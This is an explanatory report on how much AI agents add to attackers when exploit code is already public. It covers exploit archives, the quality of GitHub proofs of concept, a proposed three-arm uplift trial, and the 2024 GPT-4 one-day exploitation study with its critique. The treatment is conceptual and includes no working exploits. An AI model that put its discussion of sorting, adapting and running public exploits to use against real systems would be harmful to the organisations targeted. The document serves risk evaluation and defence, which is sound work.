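# Counterfactual uplift from AI when exploit code is already public

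## Public exploit code and the question of what AI adds

Public exploit code is freely downloadable software that breaks into other software through a known flaw. Security companies, researchers and hobbyists have published it for decades. AI systems can now search for this code, rewrite it and run it. Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with such a system and what the same attacker would have achieved without it, using a search engine, the public code and ordinary hacking tools. Those older means are the baseline, and much of the dispute over AI and hacking is about how much attackers can already do with them.

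### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue such flaws, gives each one a number. According to the program's *Terminology*, this lets people and automated tools be sure they are referring to the same flaw. People use "CVE" to mean the number, the entry or the whole catalogue.

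An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Rapid7's *Glossary*, from the security company behind the Metasploit toolkit, distinguishes the exploit, which gains access, from the payload, which runs afterwards and determines what the attacker can do with that access. People publish proof-of-concept code to show that an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, but it is often not ready for use against a real target.

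A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Once the flaw is public, it is called a one-day (or n-day) vulnerability for as long as some systems remain unpatched. Most public exploit code targets one-days, and it stays useful because patching is slow. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

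An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a browser, receives the results and continues. Retrieval means fetching outside material, here security advisories and exploit code, for a model to use while it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes retrieval as a way to keep a model's answers accurate and current by adding information from an external database.

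### Where the code is and why defenders publish it

Exploit-DB is a free archive that OffSec, a security training company, runs as a non-profit service for penetration testers (people organisations hire to attack their own systems). OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* describes it as a collection of exploits and proofs of concept from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources, for people "who need actionable data right away".

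Metasploit is closer to a finished product. Its exploits come as modules, standalone pieces of code that plug into a common framework and share its payloads. Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* call for modules that work with minimal configuration and list only the targets their authors have tested them on. Where practical, a module should also check whether a system is vulnerable. Rapid7 says Metasploit has about 4,000 vetted exploits.

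GitHub, where developers share source code, has no comparable quality standard. A repository may hold a polished tool or a code fragment that worked once on its author's computer.

Jacobs and colleagues found that 24,133 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue at the end of 2022, or about one in eight, had public exploit code. Exploit-DB covered 20,604 of them, GitHub 4,049 and Metasploit 1,905, with some overlap. Most new code, however, appeared on GitHub, the least vetted of the three collections, which gained 1,591 exploits in 2022, compared with 196 for Exploit-DB and 94 for Metasploit.

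Defenders have practical reasons to publish exploit code. A penetration tester shows a client that a flaw matters by exploiting it. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) says that researchers can study an exploit's source code to build tools that detect the attack, but concedes that such code can also do harm.

GitHub's rules on exploit code came out of a dispute in March 2021, when the company removed a proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server that attackers were already exploiting on a large scale. The security company Tenable objected in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the exploit while the attacks continued. The Hacker News (2021) described widespread criticism, and that June GitHub's *Updates to our policies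 regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted exploit research that could serve attack or defence. GitHub still permits it and reserves restrictions for rare cases of very widespread abuse in an ongoing attack. Stopping an AI model from providing a public exploit therefore does not remove that exploit from the Internet.

### From a published exploit to a compromised system

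Downloading the code is the easy part. In general terms, the attacker still has to:

1. Find the code for a given vulnerability, which may sit in one archive, in several or in none.
2. Judge whether it works, since a proof of concept may be incomplete or broken.
3. Match it to the target, because an exploit usually works only against particular versions and settings.
4. Adapt it where the target differs from the system its author used.
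5. Run it and work out from the response whether it succeeded, failed or crashed something.
6. Combine it with other steps, as a single exploit often gives only limited access.
7. Act once inside: look around, reach other machines, and take or damage whatever the attack was for.

The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-stage model of an attack: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. A script from Exploit-DB mainly helps with the exploitation stage. Metasploit covers more stages because it also supplies payloads and modules for gathering information after a break-in.

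People tried to automate the transitions between these steps well before language models. Metasploit once had two components, db_autopwn and browser_autopwn, that selected and launched exploits automatically. Its developers now write that these "rarely did what users expected" and that configuring them became a nightmare. Those components followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can read an error message, change the code and try again. This ability is the main reason to think AI might matter here even if it never contributes a new exploit.

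### The argument that AI adds little

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds to the harm that existing means already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a six-step framework around the idea. They had in mind general-purpose models whose parameters anyone can download, but the steps apply to any AI system. The analyst:

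1. names the threat and the attacker;
2. describes the risk that exists without the model;
3. describes the defences that exist without it;
4. looks for evidence that the model adds risk;
5. asks how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues' cybersecurity example is automated vulnerability detection, meaning the use of software to find flaws. Attackers, who range from lone hackers to states, already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and they had Metasploit. Defenders had layered protections and bug bounties, and could run the same detection tools on their own systems. The researchers rated the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models, and defenders were already using language models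 to extend fuzzing and explain malware.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The cybersecurity study among them, by Seger and colleagues, dealt with malware and made no comparison with what an attacker could find on the Internet. Kapoor and colleagues caution that such a gap leaves added risk unproven but does not show that there is none.

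The argument is stronger for public exploit code than for their own example, because the attacker does not need to find the flaw. Someone else has already found it, written the exploit, perhaps tested and packaged it, and posted it for free. If an AI system only provides a file that the attacker could have found with a search engine, its marginal risk is close to zero. A patch that closes the hole also stops the exploit whether a person or an agent launches it.

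*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per exploited victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. For a flaw with a good Metasploit module, that cost is already near zero without AI, so AI cannot reduce it much further. Any large effect of AI on the attack's value would have to come through the number of victims or the profit from each.

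Attackers' habits also suggest that they do not lack exploit code. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) draws on several studies in which attackers used only a fraction of the tens of thousands of available vulnerabilities. It also reports that about 600 days passed before attackers replaced an exploit at scale with a new one.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They found that cybercrime already relies heavily on old, pre-made scripts and exploits, and that low-skill users got little from AI coding tools compared with those scripts. Criminals can also buy access to compromised systems or networks of hijacked machines when they lack the skills to break in themselves, so a fair baseline for measuring what AI adds has to include that market.

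The sixth step is the weak point. The low rating in 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then. The framework is still usable, but its fourth step needs new evidence, including, for public exploits, evidence about reuse, which the 2024 example did not cover.

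### The argument that skill is scarce

The opposing view is that exploit code is abundant, but many would-be attackers cannot do the rest of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the need for expertise, time and money has long confined advanced attacks to skilled and well-resourced groups, and they propose to track how AI changes what each stage of an attack requires. On this view, an AI system that supplies the judgement needed to use a public exploit adds a lot, even though the code was already available.

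The counts in Jacobs and colleagues' study fit both views, which is part of why the dispute persists. Between July 2016 and December 2022, their sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 vulnerabilities, 6.4% of the catalogue. Since 24,133 vulnerabilities had public code, at least 11,890 of those had no recorded attempt in that period. Attackers may have had no use for them, perhaps because the software was rare or an older exploit worked. Some attackers may also have tried the code, failed to make it work and given up before any sensor detected them. The totals cannot be used to separate lack of interest from lack of skill, and they exclude earlier attacks and any the sensors could not recognise.

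There is some evidence that attackers' skill matters. Of the vulnerabilities with a Metasploit module, 60.5% saw exploitation attempts within a single 30-day window in December 2022, so the code that takes the least skill to use gets used a lot. This is suggestive at best, because module writers naturally pick flaws that matter, and attackers might have targeted those flaws anyway.

The forum study is evidence against the simplest form of the skill argument, in which a chatbot turns a beginner into a hacker. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding help mostly benefited people who already had skill, and that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. Skill could still be scarce even if the chatbots of that period couldn't supply it. The study also covered only the criminal underground, excluding states and organised crime groups, and its data predate the agents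 of late 2026.

### Measuring the difference with three arms

Both arguments are predictions about how the same sort of person would do on the same task with and without AI. Some developers' safety policies already define the risk by this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that counts only "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and proposes to measure it with controlled trials comparing groups with and without the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "net new" test, under which the harmful outcome must be unachievable with existing tools and without frontier AI, at that scale, by that actor or at that cost. It suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline, which includes all three exploit collections but not modern chatbots.

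For public exploit code, two groups are too few. They show whether AI helped, but not whether it helped by fetching public code or by reasoning about the problem. Separating those takes three arms:

- Arm A: a person with a search engine, public exploit code and existing tools.
- Arm B: the same person with the same resources, plus an AI system that cannot search.
- Arm C: the same person with the same resources, plus an AI system that can search.

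In a real trial, "the same person" stands for similar people assigned to the three arms at random, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once. The total uplift is C minus A, and C minus B is what retrieval adds.

Suppose 30% of people succeed in arm A, 45% in arm B and 60% in arm C. These and all later success rates are invented. Total uplift is 30 percentage points, of which 15 come from retrieval and 15 from the AI system without search.

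Now replace the model with one that can often write the exploit itself. To see what happens to retrieval, let r be the share of arm B's failures that searching would turn into successes. Then:

C = B + (1 − B) × r, and so C − B = (1 − B) × r

In the first example, r is 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. If r stays the same but arm B's success rate rises to 80%, only 20% of attempts are left to rescue. Retrieval rescues 27% of those, or about 5% of all attempts.

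| | Weaker model (invented) | Stronger model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A: no AI | 30% | 30% |
| B: AI without search | 45% | 80% |
| C: AI with search | 60% | about 85% |
| Total uplift, C − A | 30 points | about 55 points |
| Added by retrieval, C − B | 15 points | about 5 points |

Total uplift has nearly doubled, while the contribution of retrieval has fallen by two-thirds. A small retrieval effect is therefore no evidence that a model is harmless, because the model may no longer need the public code.

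Retrieval can also hurt, because a broken or misleading script may spoil an attempt that would have worked. If that happens to 5% of the stronger model's successes, the gain from searching drops from about 5 points to about 1.5. A very weak model also gains little, because it cannot use what it finds.

Some models can write working exploits. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), a system of parallel agents running on downloadable models, produced 157 successful exploits on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 exploitation tasks. It cost an average of $20.91 per task, or roughly $116 per success. It still failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, so retrieving public exploit code could help much more on the remaining tasks where such code exists.

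Arm B is harder to set up than it looks. Its human participants still have a browser, so they can find an exploit and paste it into the conversation. If they do, C minus B measures only the advantage of having the AI fetch the exploit. An agent tested alone has nobody to paste exploits for it, so disabling search will probably reduce its performance more. Disabling search also doesn't remove all public exploit code, because a model whose training data included GitHub or Exploit-DB may reproduce some exploits from memory.

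Small retrieval effects also take many participants to detect. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial needs about 40 people per arm to distinguish a 30% success rate from 60%, about 170 to distinguish 45% from 60%, and about 900 to distinguish 80% from 85%.

### Capability and throughput

Success rates measure only part of what an attacker might gain from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, a gain in skill that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, a gain in the scale and speed of attacks. For example, a professional might break into nine out of ten test systems with or without AI, but need a working day for each without it and an hour with it. AI would then provide no capability uplift but increase throughput about eightfold.

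Developers' thresholds track different kinds of uplift. The threshold in the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is mainly about capability. A model meets it if it would enable a moderately skilled person, with roughly undergraduate knowledge of the field, to find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling operations, which it could do without teaching its users anything new.

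*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the change in the scale of attacks as "volume uplift", which is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without it. If 100 attackers make 10 attempts each without AI, and AI brings in 50 newcomers and raises everyone's attempts to 20, the total rises from 1,000 to 3,000 and volume uplift is 3. A factor of 1.5 comes from added capability, since the newcomers could not attack before, and a factor of 2 comes from the faster pace. If the success rate also doubles, from 30% to 60%, successful attacks rise from 300 to 1,800, on the generous assumption that newcomers succeed as often as everyone else. The ratio can also fall below one, as in the paper's scenario of espionage by its most capable class of attacker, where current AI reduces the modelled number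 of attacks.

In an experiment with a time limit, a gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. A participant who would need nine hours without AI counts as a failure in an eight-hour trial, but counts as a success if AI helps them finish within the limit.

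## How much of the public exploit code works

The argument that AI adds little when exploit code is already public assumes that an attacker who searches for code will find some that works. If most of the results are broken or fake, someone has to pick out the working ones, and an AI system that does this provides more than access to the code.

### What reviewers find on GitHub

VulnCheck sells information about exploits, so its researchers read a lot of public exploit code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how they check whether the exploit in each new repository is genuine and add the accepted ones to the company's database. The team curated roughly 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025. It had reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026, and at that pace the full-year total would be about 40% higher than in 2025.

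GitHub accounts for 14–20% of the exploit code VulnCheck tracks in a given year. VulnCheck used to accept about 51% of the GitHub repositories it reviewed, but in 2026 the rate has fallen to about 45%. The most common reason for rejection is that the repository contains no exploit. It may be an empty placeholder, a summary of the flaw, or a script that only checks whether a system is vulnerable. The second most common reason is AI-generated code that looks like an exploit but doesn't work. AI also wrote many of the summaries. VulnCheck also rejects malicious programs, offers to sell an exploit through a payment link, deliberately unreadable code, and forks (copies of other people's repositories).

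The acceptance rate is only a rough guide to how much code works. The team rejects copies of working exploits as unoriginal, and a proof of concept it accepts may still not be ready for a real target. VulnCheck also benefits if customers believe that public code needs expert review.

Academic researchers who tested the code got a lower figure. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, recruited people with more than three years' experience in security to reproduce a random sample of 150 vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept reports. Two groups each attempted all 150 and compared results. Using only the information in the reports, they reproduced 42, or 28%. They reproduced 34 of the 83 vulnerabilities whose reports supplied code to run, but 8 of the 67 whose reports gave manual steps.

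Missing information was a large part of the problem. Of some 456,000 reports that Dang and colleagues analysed, 58% included the steps for triggering the flaw, and only 0.8% described how to tell that the steps had worked. But the 28% figure probably understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker's target is already running. The participants had to rebuild each vulnerable system before they could test anything, and sometimes the old software was no longer available.

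### Reviewed modules and raw code

An attacker who finds a vetted Metasploit module can skip most of the sorting through public exploits, but few vulnerabilities have such a module. The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) classed more than 98% of the exploits VulnCheck tracked in 2025 as proof-of-concept code. Only 417 new exploits were "weaponised", meaning complete enough to use repeatedly against different platforms and versions. About 70% of those were private or commercial, which leaves roughly 125 that anyone could download, nearly all from Metasploit.

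The marginal-risk argument is at its strongest for those 125 or so. For nearly everything else, the attacker starts from raw code.

React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which is widely used web software, shows how different the two kinds of source can be. After its disclosure on 3 December 2025, people rushed to publish exploits on GitHub. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that almost all of the first wave was useless AI-generated code. Metasploit's maker, Rapid7 (2025), wrote on 4 December that people had published several exploits they claimed worked, but that nobody had confirmed this. That afternoon a developer published a working proof of concept, and many others built on it. By noon on 10 December, Baines's team had accepted 128 GitHub exploits and blocked 127. Trend Micro, a security company, identified nearly 145 public proofs of concept "of various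 quality".

Some fake exploits attack the person who runs them, so a would-be attacker who can't read the code may become the victim. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022) investigated malicious proofs of concept on GitHub in *Beyond the Surface*, and their later paper *SecurePoC* presents a tool for identifying them. The security firm JFrog warned that some of the fake exploits for React2Shell contained malicious code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*.

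### Which vulnerabilities have public code

Estimates of how many vulnerabilities have public exploits range from about 2% to 26%, mainly because researchers count different things. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.1% of CVEs had public exploit code within a year. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (2026), Robin The looked only for GitHub repositories that name a CVE. Dang and colleagues searched 13 platforms, and Condon and colleagues also counted published exploit details. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the share of vulnerabilities with public exploits at 19% for the first half of 2026.

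| Source | Vulnerabilities | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 over six years | Public exploit code within 365 days | 4.1% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | All 192,035 CVEs to the end of 2022 | Code in Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit | 12.6% |
| Dang and colleagues | All 234,982 CVEs to July 2024 | A report on any of 13 platforms | 21.1% |
| Robin The | CVEs of each year, 2016–2024 | A GitHub repository naming the CVE | About 2–4% |
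| Condon and colleagues | 40,085 CVEs numbered 2025 | Code or exploit details by year-end | 26% |
| Flashpoint | 21,667 collected in the first half of 2026 | Public or functional exploit code | 19% |

The later figures use broader definitions, so together they do not show a trend. Even under the broadest definition, about three-quarters of vulnerabilities have no public exploit, and for those an AI system would have to help build one from scratch. Public exploit code is more common for serious flaws, however. Dang and colleagues found it for 13.9% of vulnerabilities scored "critical" for severity and 4.1% of those scored "low".

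Very few vulnerabilities with public exploits are known to have been attacked. Condon and colleagues counted 10,480 CVEs numbered 2025 with public exploit code or details, and only 422 CVEs from that year, with or without public code, that attackers were known to have exploited by year-end. Even if all 422 were among the 10,480, 96% of the 10,480 would have had no known attack. That share will fall somewhat as more attacks are discovered.

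### Whether publication leads to attacks

Public exploit code tends to appear quickly or not at all. Householder and colleagues found that, among vulnerabilities that got an exploit, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority took much longer. New repositories keep appearing on GitHub well after that. Robin The found that 39% were created within 30 days of the CVE's publication and 24% were created more than a year after it.

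In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those with evidence of real exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting 23.4% of them on or before the day of CVE publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. Most of those early attacks probably did not start from public code, although about 8% of the GitHub repositories in Robin The's data predate the official CVE entry. Ransomware groups depend on public code even less. According to Condon and colleagues, more than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities known to have been used in ransomware attacks were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them as zero-days. A third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

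There is some evidence that publication matters for the other attacks. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), a study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities, finds that attackers gained an average of 47 days when the exploit came out before the patch. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, which compares the spread of attacks with patching at several hundred organisations, finds that defenders are ahead most of the time if the patch comes first, but largely lose that advantage if the exploit does.

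Neither result isolates the effect of the code. An exploit that precedes the patch may be public because attackers are already using the flaw. The set of 473 vulnerabilities also excludes those with a published exploit that nobody used.

VulnCheck's decoy systems detected exploitation of React2Shell within about a day of the first working proof of concept and had recorded more than 26,000 attempts by late January 2026. Here too, attackers may not have needed the proof of concept, because the software is open source and a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from the patch, which was public from the start. Baines found a more direct sign of reuse. One public scanning script shared several arbitrary details with the attack traffic his company had recorded, which suggests that the two had code in common.

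The 2026 figures suggest that more published exploit code does not necessarily mean more attacks. VulnCheck's reviewers had far more material to assess, and the number of new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months. Yet attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, almost the same as the 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may therefore be getting faster at exploiting somewhat older flaws, although evidence about the newest ones is still coming in.

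### What bad code costs an attacker

If 45% of repositories contain a working exploit and each one a searcher tries is an independent draw, the searcher needs an average of 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, tries to find one that works. At the earlier rate of 51%, the average was just under 2. The recent increase in bad repositories adds about a quarter of a try to this searcher's average, which is too little to be much of a barrier.

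The draws are unlikely to be independent, partly because many repositories are copies. Of the 87,832 repositories in Robin The's collection, about 85% were forks, and only 19,988 had unique contents. If an exploit fails, its copies will usually fail too. VulnCheck's reviewers remove forks, but a searcher has to recognise them, and some owners rename their copies after a different CVE. In a sample of 70 repositories with altered CVE numbers, Robin The found 24 that named an unrelated or non-existent vulnerability.

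The chance of finding a working exploit also depends on when someone searches. Baines's counts for React2Shell give an average acceptance rate of 50%, but someone searching on the first day could have tried every repository without success. The same search a week later would have found dozens of valid exploits.

Success rates also differ between vulnerabilities. In an invented example, 85% of the repositories work for half of all vulnerabilities, and 5% work for the other half. The overall rate is still 45%, but the average number of tries is now (1 / 0.85 + 1 / 0.05) / 2, or about 10.6, because each vulnerability in the difficult half takes 20 tries on average. If some vulnerabilities have no working exploit, the search for those never succeeds.

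Searchers don't pick at random either, because they can see how many GitHub users have "starred" a repository to show they like it. Of the 128 accepted React2Shell exploits, 93 had one star or none and three had many more than the rest, which made those three reasonable places to start. But popularity can mislead. Condon and colleagues describe a supposed exploit for the database software Redis that had 321 stars, although its code only printed messages where the attack should have been.

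An expert has a further advantage, which is being able to test code on a system known to be vulnerable. If the exploit fails there, the exploit is at fault, and the expert moves on after one test. A novice who tries it on somebody else's system cannot tell whether the code is fake or the target is patched. Suppose 30% of targets are vulnerable (another invented figure) and a genuine exploit works on all of those. Then:

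chance that a random exploit works on a random target = 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5%

A novice who changes both the exploit and the target after every failure needs an average of 1 / 0.135, or about 7.4 tries, against the expert's 2.2. The novice also learns very little from each failure:

chance that the exploit is genuine after one failure = (0.45 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.135) = 36%

That is not much lower than the 45% the novice started with. The chance falls below 5% only after failures on eight different targets. Each attempt may also alert a defender, and each new download may infect the novice's own computer.

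Attackers who work in bulk may not bother to sort working exploits from broken ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amazon Web Services saw many of them using public React2Shell exploits that did not work in real conditions. Amazon said they valued speed over testing, and that trying several exploits at once improved the odds of finding a vulnerable system. When an attempt takes almost no effort and any victim will do, needing 7.4 tries matters little. Sorting matters more to an attacker targeting one organisation, who may get only a few attempts before somebody notices.

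### AI as a sorter, and as a victim of bad code

An AI agent could do much of this sorting. It can read the code, compare several versions, build a test system and run the code on it. For a novice, that could remove most of the penalty in the calculation above. The poor quality of public code therefore supports the view that skill is scarce, and weakens the claim that working code takes almost no effort to get without AI.

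Dang and colleagues' study includes a partial test. For the 108 vulnerabilities that participants had failed to reproduce from the reports alone, they could use their own knowledge and any available tools, including ChatGPT-4o. They reproduced another 76:

- 27 by combining several reports about the same flaw;
- 37 by having a language model fill in missing details, such as which operating system to use;
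- 9 by having a model diagnose an error;
- 3 by having a model rewrite the exploit for a different environment.

The language model therefore accounts for success in 49 of the 150 cases, and without those the success rate would have been 46% instead of 79%. In one case, it identified an incompatible compiler that the participants had not considered, and they reproduced the flaw in an hour and a half.

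The gap of 33 percentage points does not isolate the uplift from AI, because no comparison group spent the same extra time on those 49 vulnerabilities without it. Experienced researchers would presumably have solved some of them. The study also included no novices, who might have gained more from the help or been unable to use it. GPT-4o only gave advice, while current agents can run and correct the code themselves, so the result may well understate what AI can do now.

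Bad code can also mislead an AI system. Condon and colleagues found a GitHub repository that listed a supposed exploit for TP-Link routers under the CVE number of a Linux flaw and cited a nonexistent Exploit-DB entry. Google's AI-generated search summary repeated the false claim and cited the repository. An agent that relied on such a summary could waste time trying to exploit a flaw the routers do not have.

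People also mistake broken exploit code for working code. The first supposed proof of concept for React2Shell did not exploit the flaw, but researchers and defenders copied from it, and some of the material ended up in published analyses. h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025), in *The PoC Pollution Problem*, warn that broken AI-generated exploits waste the time of engineers who write attack-detection rules and leave dangerous blind spots. Bad public code hinders both attackers and defenders, so an AI system that is good at telling working exploits from broken ones would help both.

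An agent that runs code is more likely to spot a fake than one that only reads about it. The Next Web reports that JFrog investigated six supposedly critical flaws in the database software SQLite and found that all were fictional. The proof-of-concept code ran without causing a crash, so a simple test would have raised suspicion. Other fakes are harder to catch by running them. Condon and colleagues describe one that imitates a successful break-in by opening a connection from the user's own computer, without using the vulnerability. An agent could mistake that connection for success, and because so few reports describe what success looks like, it would often have to work that out for itself.

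These individual incidents don't establish an error rate for agents. Measuring one would require a trial that ran both real and fake exploits against patched and unpatched targets, and recorded how often the agent could tell whether a fake exploit or a patched target had caused a failure.

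## The 2024 GPT-4 experiment and the dispute over web search

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4, web search and a terminal had exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities. Ten days later, a critic replied that most of the 15 already had public exploits, which the agent could have looked up. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because the researchers never reported a run without web search.

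### The experiment

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) took 14 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. All were in open-source software, including websites, Python packages and a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Eight had "high" or "critical" severity scores. The team kept only vulnerabilities they could reproduce, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in a sandbox.

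Their agent was 91 lines of code that connected a language model to a browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search results. The agent could also read the CVE description, a short official summary of the flaw. The researchers prompted the model to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. They checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of individual attempts succeeded. The 87% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can retry freely, and the 40% figure for one whose target may notice a failed attempt. Both are imprecise because so few vulnerabilities were tested. The 95% confidence interval for the 87% figure is about 60% to 98%.

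The agent failed to exploit two of the vulnerabilities. One was in a web application whose JavaScript menus the agent could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of them. It could hardly have memorised exploits for those nine, but it could still have found them online.

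### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Nine other models scored zero, as did ZAP and Metasploit, which Fang and colleagues tested as vulnerability scanners. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still repeats the contrast between 87% and zero, in a passage that leaves out the web search and calls the scanners commercial, although both are open-source.

Neither tool fairly represents an attacker without AI. The researchers could not run them on several vulnerabilities, such as those in Python packages, so their zero success rate partly reflects tests that never took place. Metasploit needs a module for each vulnerability, and the 11 newest had been public for less than eleven weeks when the paper came out. A human attacker can also read a CVE description, look for an exploit online and adapt it to the target, which neither tool does.

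The team had dropped every vulnerability they could not reproduce themselves, so skilled people had in effect already scored 100%. For attackers as good as the researchers, the agent offered no capability uplift on this set and could only save time. It might have helped novices much more, a possibility that RAND's later trial addresses.

The scores of zero for the other nine models are more informative. Those models ran in the same framework, apparently with the same search tool, which suggests that access to public exploits was not enough. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models were much worse at using tools.

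### Rohlf's reply

The best-known objection came from the security researcher Chris Rohlf, whose *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) called the agent's web search a critical piece of information. Rohlf searched for public exploits and found them for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's companion to the CVE catalogue, linked to all of these exploits, and its entry was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long.

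Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had pieced together existing content and code snippets, and had not shown that it could analyse a flaw and write an exploit. He also objected that Fang and colleagues had published neither their agent's code nor its outputs, so nobody could check where each exploit came from. They had also withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request.

Eleven out of 15 is far above the one in five that Dang and colleagues found across all CVEs. Fang and colleagues' selection rule probably explains much of the difference, because a flaw is easier to reproduce when someone has published how to exploit it. The agent's 87% success rate may therefore overstate how well it would have done on a typical vulnerability.

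But public exploits cannot explain the whole result. Rohlf's count leaves four vulnerabilities without one, and the agent failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. A repost of his article, CTFIOT's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, includes his list, which marks a flaw in the networking software Peering Manager as having no public exploit. The agent exploited that flaw. It also succeeded with ACIDRain, the attack from the academic paper, for which it had to place a test order in an online shop, then write and run code to exploit a flaw in how the shop's database handled simultaneous requests. The agent may have had help even in these cases, because an advisory or a paper can explain an attack in detail without supplying the code.

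Rohlf wrote that a true test would give GPT-4 the CVE description and no way to search. He tried this on one vulnerability and GPT-4 failed, because the description omitted a technical detail that the public exploits contain. A single attempt proves little, and he does not mention giving GPT-4 a terminal or test system, which an agent might have used to find the missing detail by trial and error.

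He complained more broadly that people confuse "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". Attackers already had tools to automate every stage of an attack, and he thought language models were good at joining those tools together and scaling up manual work. He therefore conceded some throughput uplift but denied capability uplift. His denial is convincing for experts, who can join the tools themselves, but much less so for people who can't.

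Rohlf also saw little evidence that models could exploit complex or novel flaws. That part of his argument is now out of date. Heelan reports in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that agents have built exploits for a flaw that had no public exploit.

### The missing condition

Fang and colleagues varied GPT-4's information only by providing or withholding the CVE description. They do not mention removing the search tool in either case.

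| | Search available | Search switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **With CVE description** | 13 of 15 (87%) | Not reported |
| **Without CVE description** | 1 of 15 (7%) | Not reported |

A comparison across the top row would test Rohlf's claim. The researchers instead compared the two results in the left-hand column and concluded from the drop from 87% to 7% that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

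That drop does not measure how much the agent relied on retrieval, because removing the description also makes the search tool nearly useless. An agent that doesn't know which flaw it is attacking doesn't know what to search for. An agent that copied every exploit from the web and one that wrote every exploit itself might both score 13 out of 15 with the description, and both would do badly without it because neither would know which flaw to attack. Only switching off the search would tell them apart, because the copying agent would fall to around zero while the other would stay at 13.

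Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. Knowing roughly what was wrong was evidently not enough, and the agent did far better when it had the description and could look up the details. This fits Rohlf's reading, but the agent may also have used up its effort on finding the flaw. Runs took a similar number of actions on average, 24.3 with the description and 21.3 without it, so an agent that first had to find the flaw had fewer actions left for exploiting it.

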